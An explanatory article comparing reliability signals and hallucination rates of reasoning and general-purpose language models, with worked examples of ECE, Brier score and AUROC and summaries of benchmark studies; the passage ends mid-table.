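# Reliability Signals from Reasoning and General-Purpose Language Models

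## The two kinds of model and how a signal is judged

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. People ask these models about medicine, law, mathematics and many other subjects, and the answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. Researchers call a false answer presented as fact a hallucination.

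A reliability signal is anything available with an answer, apart from the answer itself, that may indicate whether it is correct. A user can ask the model how sure it is and get a stated confidence, such as "90%" or "very likely". A programmer may be able to read the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer, or may send the same question twenty times and count how often the answers agree. Some models write pages of working before they answer, and the amount, which varies from question to question, is also a signal. So is the model declining to answer, as it sometimes does.

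How much a signal can be trusted may depend on the kind of model that produced it. A general-purpose model answers directly or after a short explanation. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, called its reasoning trace, before answering.

### How developers make each kind

A general-purpose model usually goes through three stages of training. In pretraining, the developer uses an enormous collection of text to adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well produce another exam question. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model further on requests paired with good responses. In the last stage, preference training, people or models used in their place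 compare several responses to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of response they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

Preference training already affects one of the signals, token probability. Pretraining pushes a model's token probabilities towards the real frequencies of tokens because matching them improves prediction, but training on a judge's preferences adds no such pressure. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, note that token probabilities can match success rates well after pretraining and that reinforcement learning from human feedback spoils the match.

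General-purpose models can also write out their reasoning steps when prompted to. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The user can put a few worked examples that include the steps into the prompt, or add a line such as "Let's think step by step". In one of the survey's examples, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Without the steps, the output is just "The answer is 4", whereas with them the model first halves 16 to get 8 golf balls and then halves 8 to get 4 blue ones.

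A reasoning model writes out its working unprompted and at far greater length, because it has had further training to do so. There are two main methods for this training, and many models have been trained with both.

One route is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A short program does the checking. It might compare the model's final number with an answer key, or run the model's code against a set of tests, and the score is normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A common algorithm for turning those scores into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), whose arithmetic appears in Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem. Each attempt gets a reward r, and the algorithm converts the reward into an "advantage":

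advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the two successes and lowers the probability of those in the six failures, with a cap on how far one update can move the model. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

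The basic formula has no term for confidence, though developers can add one. A correct answer earns the same 1 whether the model guessed it or derived it properly, and a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model worded it hesitantly or confidently. So even if this training makes a model right more often, there's no obvious reason to expect the model to get better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. It won't necessarily get worse at this either, so researchers have to measure the effect on each signal.

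DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made simple automatic checks popular. Before that, developers relied more on reward models, which are separate networks that grade the output. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole response, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

The other route is imitation, in which the developer collects long traces, often from an existing reasoning model, and fine-tunes a second model to reproduce them. Some traces come from search. In the o1-journey project, described in the survey by Wang and colleagues, researchers built a tree of possible reasoning steps, scored each branch for correctness, and walked through the tree in an order that included wrong turns and backtracking. The resulting text reads like someone making a mistake, noticing it and backing up, and a model that imitates it learns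 to do this along with the mathematics.

Neither route changes the design of the network. The survey finds no obvious structural difference between chat models and reasoning models, most of which begin as chat models. Researchers can therefore compare a starting model with the reasoning models trained from it. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) does this with four reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Two of them, iw-SFT and OpenThinker2, were made by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B on public data, so the researchers knew exactly what the extra training consisted of. The training of the other two is less clear, because R1-Distill was trained on private data, starting from the version without instruction tuning, and Skywork-OR1 was trained from R1-Distill.

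### Reasoning as a setting

Early reasoning models were separate products that users chose by name. Many current models are hybrids that can work as either kind, depending on a field in the request. One example is DeepSeek's V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. The sample code in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model on one's own machines, sends the question "What is 17 times 19?" to the same weights with thinking off, high and at maximum.

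Companies that keep their weights private offer a similar control, but several have begun to remove the option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI calls the control reasoning effort and gives it values from "none" to "max", though a given model may accept only some of them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", so each can serve as either kind of model. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept it.

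Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer's guide to the same feature in its Claude models, lists which models let the caller turn thinking off. Claude Sonnet 5 does, and so do Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 if the effort setting is "high" or lower. Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't accept the ordinary off setting but has another that removes the thinking before an answer. Thinking can't be turned off in Claude Opus 5.5 or in any Fable or Mythos model. The default also changed between Claude Opus 4.8, which thinks only if the request turns thinking on, and Claude Opus 5, which thinks unless the request turns it off. A tester who sends both the same question without a thinking setting is therefore testing the first as a general-purpose model and the second as a reasoning model, perhaps without noticing.

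Google's Gemini models have changed in the same way. In the 2.5 series, the caller sets a thinking budget in tokens, which the model may overshoot or undershoot. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the budget can range from 0, which means no thinking, to 24,576. Google replaced the budget with named levels in the Gemini 3 series. Gemini 3.1 Pro always thinks. Some of the smaller Gemini 3 models have a "minimal" level that behaves like no thinking on most questions, though Google doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash return an error if a request asks for the "minimal" level.

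These restrictions make it harder to compare the two kinds of model. The cleanest test runs the same weights with reasoning on and then off. Researchers can still do this with open models and with many of the smaller or older closed ones, but not with OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models. A comparison between, say, GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning and GPT-6 Luna without it mixes the effect of reasoning with the effects of all the other differences between the two models.

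Whether and how much a model reasons is also partly automatic. Google describes "dynamic thinking", in which the model adjusts the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the request, and OpenAI describes much the same behavior at every effort level. Claude can skip reasoning altogether. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, it almost always thinks at the "high" setting, may skip thinking on simple queries at "medium", and skips it at "low" on simple tasks where speed matters most. Answers from one model at one setting can therefore be a mixture of direct and reasoned ones, with easy questions mostly answered directly. When studying the signals, it would help to record whether the model reasoned for each answer. This is possible with Claude, because its response contains no thinking block when it skips thinking.

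In some models, the effort setting controls more than reasoning. Anthropic explains that in Claude it affects how much work the model puts into the whole response, including the visible text, so low and high effort differ in more than the length of the reasoning trace.

### What comes back with an answer

Most programs reach these models through an API, an interface that lets one program send a request to another and get a structured reply. The reply always contains the text of the answer. It may also contain token probabilities, counts of the tokens the model generated, and the reasoning trace, either in full or in summary.

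A general-purpose model has no separate reasoning trace that a developer could hide. Any explanation it gives is part of the visible answer, so the visible token count covers everything it wrote. The only other thing to check is whether the developer returns token probabilities. There is more to check for a reasoning model, and developers differ in what they make available.

| Developer | Reasoning trace | Size of the trace | Token probabilities |
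|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hidden, with a summary on request | Exact count of reasoning tokens | Only at effort "none" |
| Anthropic | A summary or an empty block, never the raw text | Included in the billed output tokens | None documented in the guide to thinking |
| Google, Gemini 3 and 2.5 | Hidden, with a summary on request | Exact count of thinking tokens | Available for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently withdrawn for Gemini 3 |
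| DeepSeek | Full text, in its own field | Countable from the text | Available to anyone who runs the open weights |

The DeepSeek row draws on *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide to its API. The last column of that row applies to every open-weight model, because anyone who runs the weights can read every probability the model computes for both the trace and the answer, and can record the network's internal activity.

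Token probabilities are getting harder to obtain from closed models. OpenAI tells programmers to remove the request fields that ask for them when effort is set to anything other than "none". Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform and presented them as a tool for building more reliable applications. Within about a year, a programmer, J_Kvt, complained on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing for the newer models. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return the probabilities and that this is intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it fits what J_Kvt saw, and it fits what Mei and colleagues noted in 2025, that the leading closed reasoning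 models already did not provide token probabilities.

Summaries are a poor substitute for the trace as a signal. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, so a "maybe" or a "wait" in it may be the second model's wording. The summary's length also differs from that of the full reasoning, which is what Anthropic bills for. A caller can still estimate the trace's length by subtracting the visible answer's tokens from the total output tokens. Asking Claude to copy its private reasoning into the answer may not work, because several recent models can refuse.

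Anyone can still sample a model repeatedly if they pay for each repeat, but callers have lost some control over the sampling. Researchers who measure agreement between repeated answers have often wanted to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. OpenAI has callers omit this setting whenever reasoning is on. Recent Claude models return an error for any value other than the default, and since the October 2026 API version, every Claude model returns an error for any value at all. DeepSeek accepts the setting in thinking mode but ignores it. In each case, the agreement between answers reflects the level of randomness the developer chose.

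A caller of a closed reasoning model typically has the answer, a stated confidence if the prompt asks for one, a rough idea of the reasoning's length, and as many repeated samples as the budget allows. Someone running an open model also has the token probabilities and the full reasoning trace.

### Calibration and discrimination

To compare signals, researchers need a way to score them. Suppose each answer has a confidence score c between 0 and 1, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A good confidence score has two separate properties.

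Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Of all the answers with a confidence of 80%, 80% should be right, and likewise for every other value. In symbols, perfect calibration means that

P(z = 1 | c = p) = p for every p

where the left side is the probability that an answer is right given that its confidence is p. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever scale it uses. A signal can have either property without the other, which is easiest to see with numbers.

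Suppose two models each answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right and three wrong. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Model B gives 0.9 to seven answers, six right and one wrong, and 0.5 to the other three, one right and two wrong.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

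ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. Zero is best. All of Model A's answers fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is 0.20. Model B has two bins. In the 0.9 bin the accuracy is 6/7, or about 0.857, which leaves a gap of 0.043. In the 0.5 bin the accuracy is 1/3, a gap of 0.167. Weighted by 7/10 and 3/10, the gaps contribute 0.03 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.08.

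The Brier score skips the bins and takes the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) × sum over answers of (c − z)²

A score of zero is again best. For Model A, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. For Model B, the six confident right answers contribute 0.01 each, the confident wrong one contributes 0.81, and the three answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 3 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.162.

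Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (the name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but nobody needs the curve to understand the number). It is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (W + T / 2) / (R × F)

R is the number of right answers and F the number of wrong ones, so R × F is the number of possible pairs. W counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and T counts the ties. A signal that carries no information about correctness scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Each model has 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, which gives 21 pairs. For Model A all 21 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. For Model B, the six right answers at 0.9 have higher confidence than the two wrong answers at 0.5, so W is 12. The same six tie with the wrong answer at 0.9,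 and the right answer at 0.5 ties with the two wrong ones at 0.5, so T is 8. In the remaining pair, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The AUROC is (12 + 8/2) / 21, or about 0.76.

Model B does best on all three measures, but the measures do not always agree. A Model C that gave 0.7 to every answer, with an accuracy of 0.7, would have an ECE of zero, the best possible, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to believe. Devic and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in their paper on confidence priors, both use this kind of case to warn against relying on ECE alone. A Model D that gave 0.3 to all seven right answers and 0.2 to all three wrong ones would rank the answers perfectly, even though those values would be badly wrong as probabilities.

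| Model | Confidence it gives | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 always | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.162 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.7 always | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 if right, 0.2 if wrong | 0.55 | 0.355 | 1 |

The difference between Models C and D also appears in practice. When Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with an extra reward for calibrated confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, so the training moved it toward Model C.

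The Brier score responds to both properties, and a little algebra shows how. Take a group of answers that share the confidence c, and let p be the share of them that are right. Their average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second term measures miscalibration and is zero when c equals p. A model therefore gets its best expected score by giving its true chance of being right, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The first term is large when the group mixes right and wrong answers and small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Model A's score is made up of 0.21 from the mixture and 0.04 from its overconfidence. Model C's score is only the 0.21. Model B does better than both because it splits the answers into a group that is mostly right and a group that is mostly wrong. Because the Brier score is a single number, readers can't tell from it alone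 which term is responsible for a poor score.

The constant-confidence problem is one reason Devic and colleagues prefer AUROC for signals that need no training. Another is that many signals aren't probabilities. If a model answers "very likely", the ECE and the Brier score depend on whether a researcher counts that as 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. The AUROC stays the same as long as the order of the phrases does. The length of a reasoning trace is even harder to convert into a probability. A trace of 4,000 tokens has no obvious equivalent percentage, but a researcher can still treat shorter traces as more confident and compute an AUROC.

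Another weakness of ECE is that it can improve simply because accuracy rises. Suppose two models both assign 0.9 confidence to every answer. One is right 90% of the time and has an ECE of zero, while the other is right half the time and has an ECE of 0.40. Neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The more accurate model just has fewer errors to be overconfident about, an effect Mei and colleagues describe as high accuracy masking overconfidence. Where reasoning raises accuracy, ECE may therefore improve even if confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

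ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Model D's ECE of 0.55 assumes that 0.2 and 0.3 go into separate bins. If they share a bin, the average confidence is 0.27 and the accuracy is 0.7, which gives an ECE of 0.43. The ECE is lower because the model's overconfidence on wrong answers cancels part of its underconfidence on right ones. Ten answers are also far too few for a real test. Model B's AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.94 if a marker decided that its confident wrong answer was right.

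### Selective answering

The most direct use of a reliability signal is to hold some answers back. The caller sets a threshold, accepts the answers that score above it, and handles the rest differently, for example by sending them to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. This is selective answering, which papers often call selective prediction. The model answers every question and the caller decides which answers to use, whereas in abstention the model itself declines to answer.

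With Model B, the obvious threshold is between 0.5 and 0.9. The caller keeps the seven answers scored 0.9, which are 70% of the total. Only one of them is wrong, so the error rate drops from 30% to 14%, but one of the three withheld answers was right. No threshold helps with Model A, because all ten answers have the same score and the caller must keep all of them or none. Model C has the same problem despite its perfect ECE.

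A caller who knew to set the threshold at 0.25 would keep all seven of Model D's right answers and none of its wrong ones. But a caller who took the numbers at face value and required a confidence of at least 0.5 would reject every answer. Discrimination determines how good the best threshold can be. To find that threshold, the caller needs either a calibrated signal or a batch of past answers already known to be right or wrong.

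Calibration matters again when mistakes do harm. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 8, which is plausible for medical or legal questions. Passing on an answer then gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 8/9, or about 0.889. Model B's confident answers come with a confidence of 0.9, just above this threshold, so a caller who trusts that number passes them on and expects a small gain. But the true share of right answers in that group is 0.857. The six right answers gain 6 points and the one wrong answer loses 8, so the caller ends up 2 points behind despite using the better of the two models and a threshold that looked safe.

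## Accuracy and hallucination rates by model type

Models A and B were equally accurate, which made their confidence easy to compare. Real models differ in how often they are wrong and how often they decline to answer. Studies comparing reasoning and general-purpose models on both counts seem to conflict, with some finding that reasoning reduces hallucination and others that it increases it. They disagree partly because they calculate the hallucination rate differently.

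### Three rates from one set of answers

Suppose a general-purpose model and a reasoning model take the same test of 100 factual questions. The general-purpose model gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 40. The reasoning model gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Researchers can divide the number of wrong answers by any of three totals.

| Wrong answers as a share of | General-purpose model | Reasoning model |
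|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20/100 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Questions the model attempted | 20/60 = 33% | 30/90 = 33% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 20/60 = 33% | 30/40 = 75% |

(The general-purpose model has a denominator of 60 twice by coincidence. It attempted 60 questions, and it also failed to get 60 right.)

Dividing the number of false answers by all questions shows how often a user who asks something gets a false answer. Dividing it by attempted questions shows how often the answers a model gives are false, and the two models do equally well on this measure. Dividing it by the questions the model did not get right shows how often it gave a false answer instead of declining.

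This last rate can rise when a model improves. If the general-purpose model learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, and nothing else changed, it would have 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined. Its rate would rise from 33% to 50%, because the 20 wrong answers would be out of 40 questions it didn't get right instead of 60. A high rate means that the model usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't show how many false answers the model gives overall.

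The more useful model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, the general-purpose model scores 40 − 20k and the reasoning model 60 − 30k. At k = 1 the reasoning model scores higher, 30 to 20, and at k = 2 both score zero. With the penalty of 8 from the earlier example, they score −120 and −180, so a caller who can't filter the answers would do better to use neither.

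### Where reasoning raises accuracy

The size of the accuracy gain depends heavily on the subject. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, gives scores for V4 Pro with reasoning off, at high effort and at maximum effort, all using the same weights.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
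| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 82.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short questions about facts | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |

Reasoning at high effort cuts V4 Pro's error rate on competition mathematics problems from 68% to 6%. These problems take many steps, which a model can't work through if it has to answer immediately. The same setting raises accuracy by only about one percentage point on questions such as when a minor politician was born, which have no steps to work through.

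Reasoning can still help with facts, since maximum effort adds nearly 12 points more. The smaller V4 Flash also improves on SimpleQA-Verified, from 23.1% with reasoning off to 34.1% at maximum effort, but it remains well below V4 Pro with reasoning off. In mathematics, however, V4 Flash at high effort scores 91.9% on HMMT, about three times as much as V4 Pro without reasoning. Reasoning can make up for a smaller model's disadvantage in mathematics, but it can't supply facts the model never stored. DeepSeek explains that models with more parameters retain more knowledge from pretraining.

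In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew, so a user who takes a single answer gets less of the benefit than the results at higher k suggest.

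One possible explanation was that the extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original trace. Compared with reasoning off, this filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank, and filler never matched real reasoning.

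The content of the trace accounts for most of the remaining gain. The researchers extracted the facts the model recalled in its trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning turned off. Adding these facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. Related facts seem to make the right one easier to retrieve. But the model generates these facts itself, and some are false. The researchers checked each fact with a search-enabled model and found that traces containing false facts were substantially more likely to end in a false answer.

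Reasoning is also limited in which facts it can retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has encoded but can't recall directly from facts that it hasn't encoded. In reasoning models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts but at most 20% of the unencoded ones. For most unencoded facts, a reasoning model must therefore decline or guess, like any other model. Training can probably raise this limit, though. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning about facts by default, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can teach them to do it better.

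### What the training does

Comparing a finished model with reasoning on and off doesn't show whether training it to reason damaged its knowledge of facts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with the models they came from, or with the closest available. They used two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA, and sorted the reasoning models by training method. These are six of their twelve pairs.

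| Training | Comparison | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
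| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning improved on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and two of them also did so on SimpleQA. The five trained by imitation alone had lower average accuracy than their starting models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

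MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost 30 points on TriviaQA, and it seems unlikely that it forgot that much. Yao and colleagues looked at how much each kind of training changed the weights and concluded that the losses can't be explained simply by forgetting. They attribute them instead to two behaviors. In "flaw repetition", the model tries what look like several approaches but keeps following the same mistaken idea, and in "think-answer mismatch", its final answer doesn't match its reasoning. Both were more common in models that had been through only one of the two training stages.

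The gains in the two-stage group are mostly small, and some of the model pairs are not well matched. DeepSeek-R1 started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, but the researchers had to compare it with the instruction-tuned version. Qwen3-32B is the best-controlled case because the same model was tested in two modes, and its gains were 0.9 and 4.0 points. The study's title is also a problem because the study measures accuracy, which counts wrong answers and refusals both as failures. A model that declined to answer instead of guessing would hallucinate less but score lower.

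Li and Ng (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They compared six pairs of models, with and without reasoning training, and report dramatically more hallucination after reasoning training on all three tests they used. In TruthfulQA and HalluQA, the model writes an answer and a judge model decides whether it is truthful. In HaluEval, the model sees two candidate answers and has to say which is factually correct.

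Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with opposite results. Both results could be right, because recalling an obscure date is a different task from choosing between two candidate answers, where a long trace may lead the model to abandon a correct first answer. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. By design, this sample excludes every question on which reasoning corrected a mistake, so it shows how reasoning fails but not whether it causes more errors than it corrects.

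Li and Ng also give a mathematical argument for why rewarding only the final answer could cause hallucination. Let p be the chance that the model answers correctly and earns the reward of 1. In the simplest version of the training, the model learns only from successes. The size of the average update is proportional to p, and the variance of the updates is proportional to p(1 − p). The variance relative to the square of the average is therefore

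p(1 − p) / p² = (1 − p) / p

At p = 0.5 this value is 1, but at p = 0.01 it is 99. On hard questions the model gets almost no signal except for an occasional large jump, which makes training unstable. The second part of the argument is that the model must keep its outputs varied to find any right answers, and varied outputs include more false statements. The third is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't steer it away from that answer, as in a GRPO group where every attempt fails.

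The argument is plausible for reinforcement learning, but only two of Li and Ng's six pairs test it directly. The other four compare an ordinary model with one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, which doesn't involve these rewards. Those four fit better with Yao and colleagues' finding that imitation alone lowers factual accuracy.

### Invented terms and simulated worlds

Researchers who test models on real facts can't easily tell what the models had a chance to learn. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid this problem in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 plausible inventions, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 3 billion documents. Some questions ask whether the thing exists, while others assume it does and ask what it means, when it originated or where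 it was discovered. Every reply that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is a share of all questions.

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more. When asked what an invented term means, the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B made something up 55% of the time at low effort, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did so 67% of the time. Four of the six smaller open models at the core of the study had rates between 9% and 28%. Of the other two, Mistral 7B had a rate of 55%, and Gemma 3 12B had a rate of 87%, higher than either reasoning model. The study doesn't compare the reasoning models with the models they were built from, so developers' choices other than reasoning training could explain their higher rates.

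Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium cut GPT-OSS-20B's rate from 55% to 41% on questions about meaning and from 55% to 31% on questions about dates. These figures include only finished replies, though, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens before it answered. They therefore exclude the longest traces, which might have ended differently.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on small worlds in which a computer program can determine every true answer. Some are grids of rooms with doors, rivers, fire and floodwater, presented to the model as text. The others are chess positions and long records of terminal commands. The model answers questions about what is there, what happened earlier or what would happen next. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is 100% minus accuracy. Several models took the tests with reasoning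 on and off.

| World | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 4.8% (high) |
| Grids | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 8.0% (high) |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% (medium) |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% (medium) |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 3.4% (high) |
| Terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 16.1% (high) |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate on the chess questions fell from nearly half to almost zero, while its grid results showed no difference. Some of the chess questions require the model to follow dozens of moves without seeing the board, and writing out intermediate steps helps with that kind of task.

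The chess gap probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, however, because the general-purpose models had very little space for working. Liu and colleagues normally allowed 256 tokens for an answer and a further 16,000 for thinking, so a general-purpose model that might have written out the position after each move had no room to do so. For this reason, they treat the gap in the terminal tests as an upper bound.

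The average for the grids also combines two opposite effects in Claude Sonnet 4.6. High effort reduced its errors on questions about what is directly visible from 2.8% to 1.0%, but raised its errors on questions about cause and effect from 19.7% to 25.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that careful rereading helps with visible facts, whereas predicting how a flood will spread gives the model more chances to invent a plausible intermediate state. GPT-5.5's errors on cause and effect barely changed, from 24.5% without reasoning to 24.7% at high effort, so reasoning does not always cause this harm.

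### Long answers with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary use than one-line questions about invented terms or flooded rooms. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model, playing the user, generates two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judge model retrieves the sources and checks the claims against them. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For code, where citations are rare, it is the share of responses that install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

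These rates are high partly because the test is strict. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so a true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. The judge is also imperfect, and agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The averages over the four subjects were as follows.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, with web search |
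|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% | not tested |

Reasoning lowered the hallucination rate by 7 points in GPT-5 and 5 points in GPT-5.2, and made no real difference in DeepSeek-V3.2. Other changes lowered it more. Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, with reasoning off in both, lowered the rate by 13 points, as did switching from GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, to the full GPT-5. Adding web search to GPT-5.2 with reasoning lowered its rate by almost 16 points.

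The effect of reasoning also varies by subject. It reduced GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions from 46.4% to 33.5%, but the model's rate on medical guidelines rose slightly, from 72.7% to 74.0%. Once a model is reasoning, more effort doesn't reliably help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels. Fan and colleagues point out that models tend to write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more claims to get wrong. GPT-5.2's legal answers cited 647 different sources with reasoning off and 920 at high effort.

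Studies can also disagree because they measure different kinds of hallucination. A University of Hong Kong (HKU) ranking of 2025 models gives separate scores for avoiding factual hallucinations and for faithfulness, which usually means sticking to the instructions and text that the user supplied. Thinking raised Claude 4 Opus's factual score from 64 to 73 but lowered its faithfulness score from 96 to 92. The scores of ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro changed in the same directions, from 57 to 60 and from 88 to 84. Two models with differences of 3 to 9 points are weak evidence, but a study that measured only one kind of hallucination in them would have reached the opposite conclusion about thinking from a study that measured only the other.

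### Developer and generation

Much of the belief that reasoning models hallucinate more goes back to PersonQA, an OpenAI test made up of questions about public figures. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
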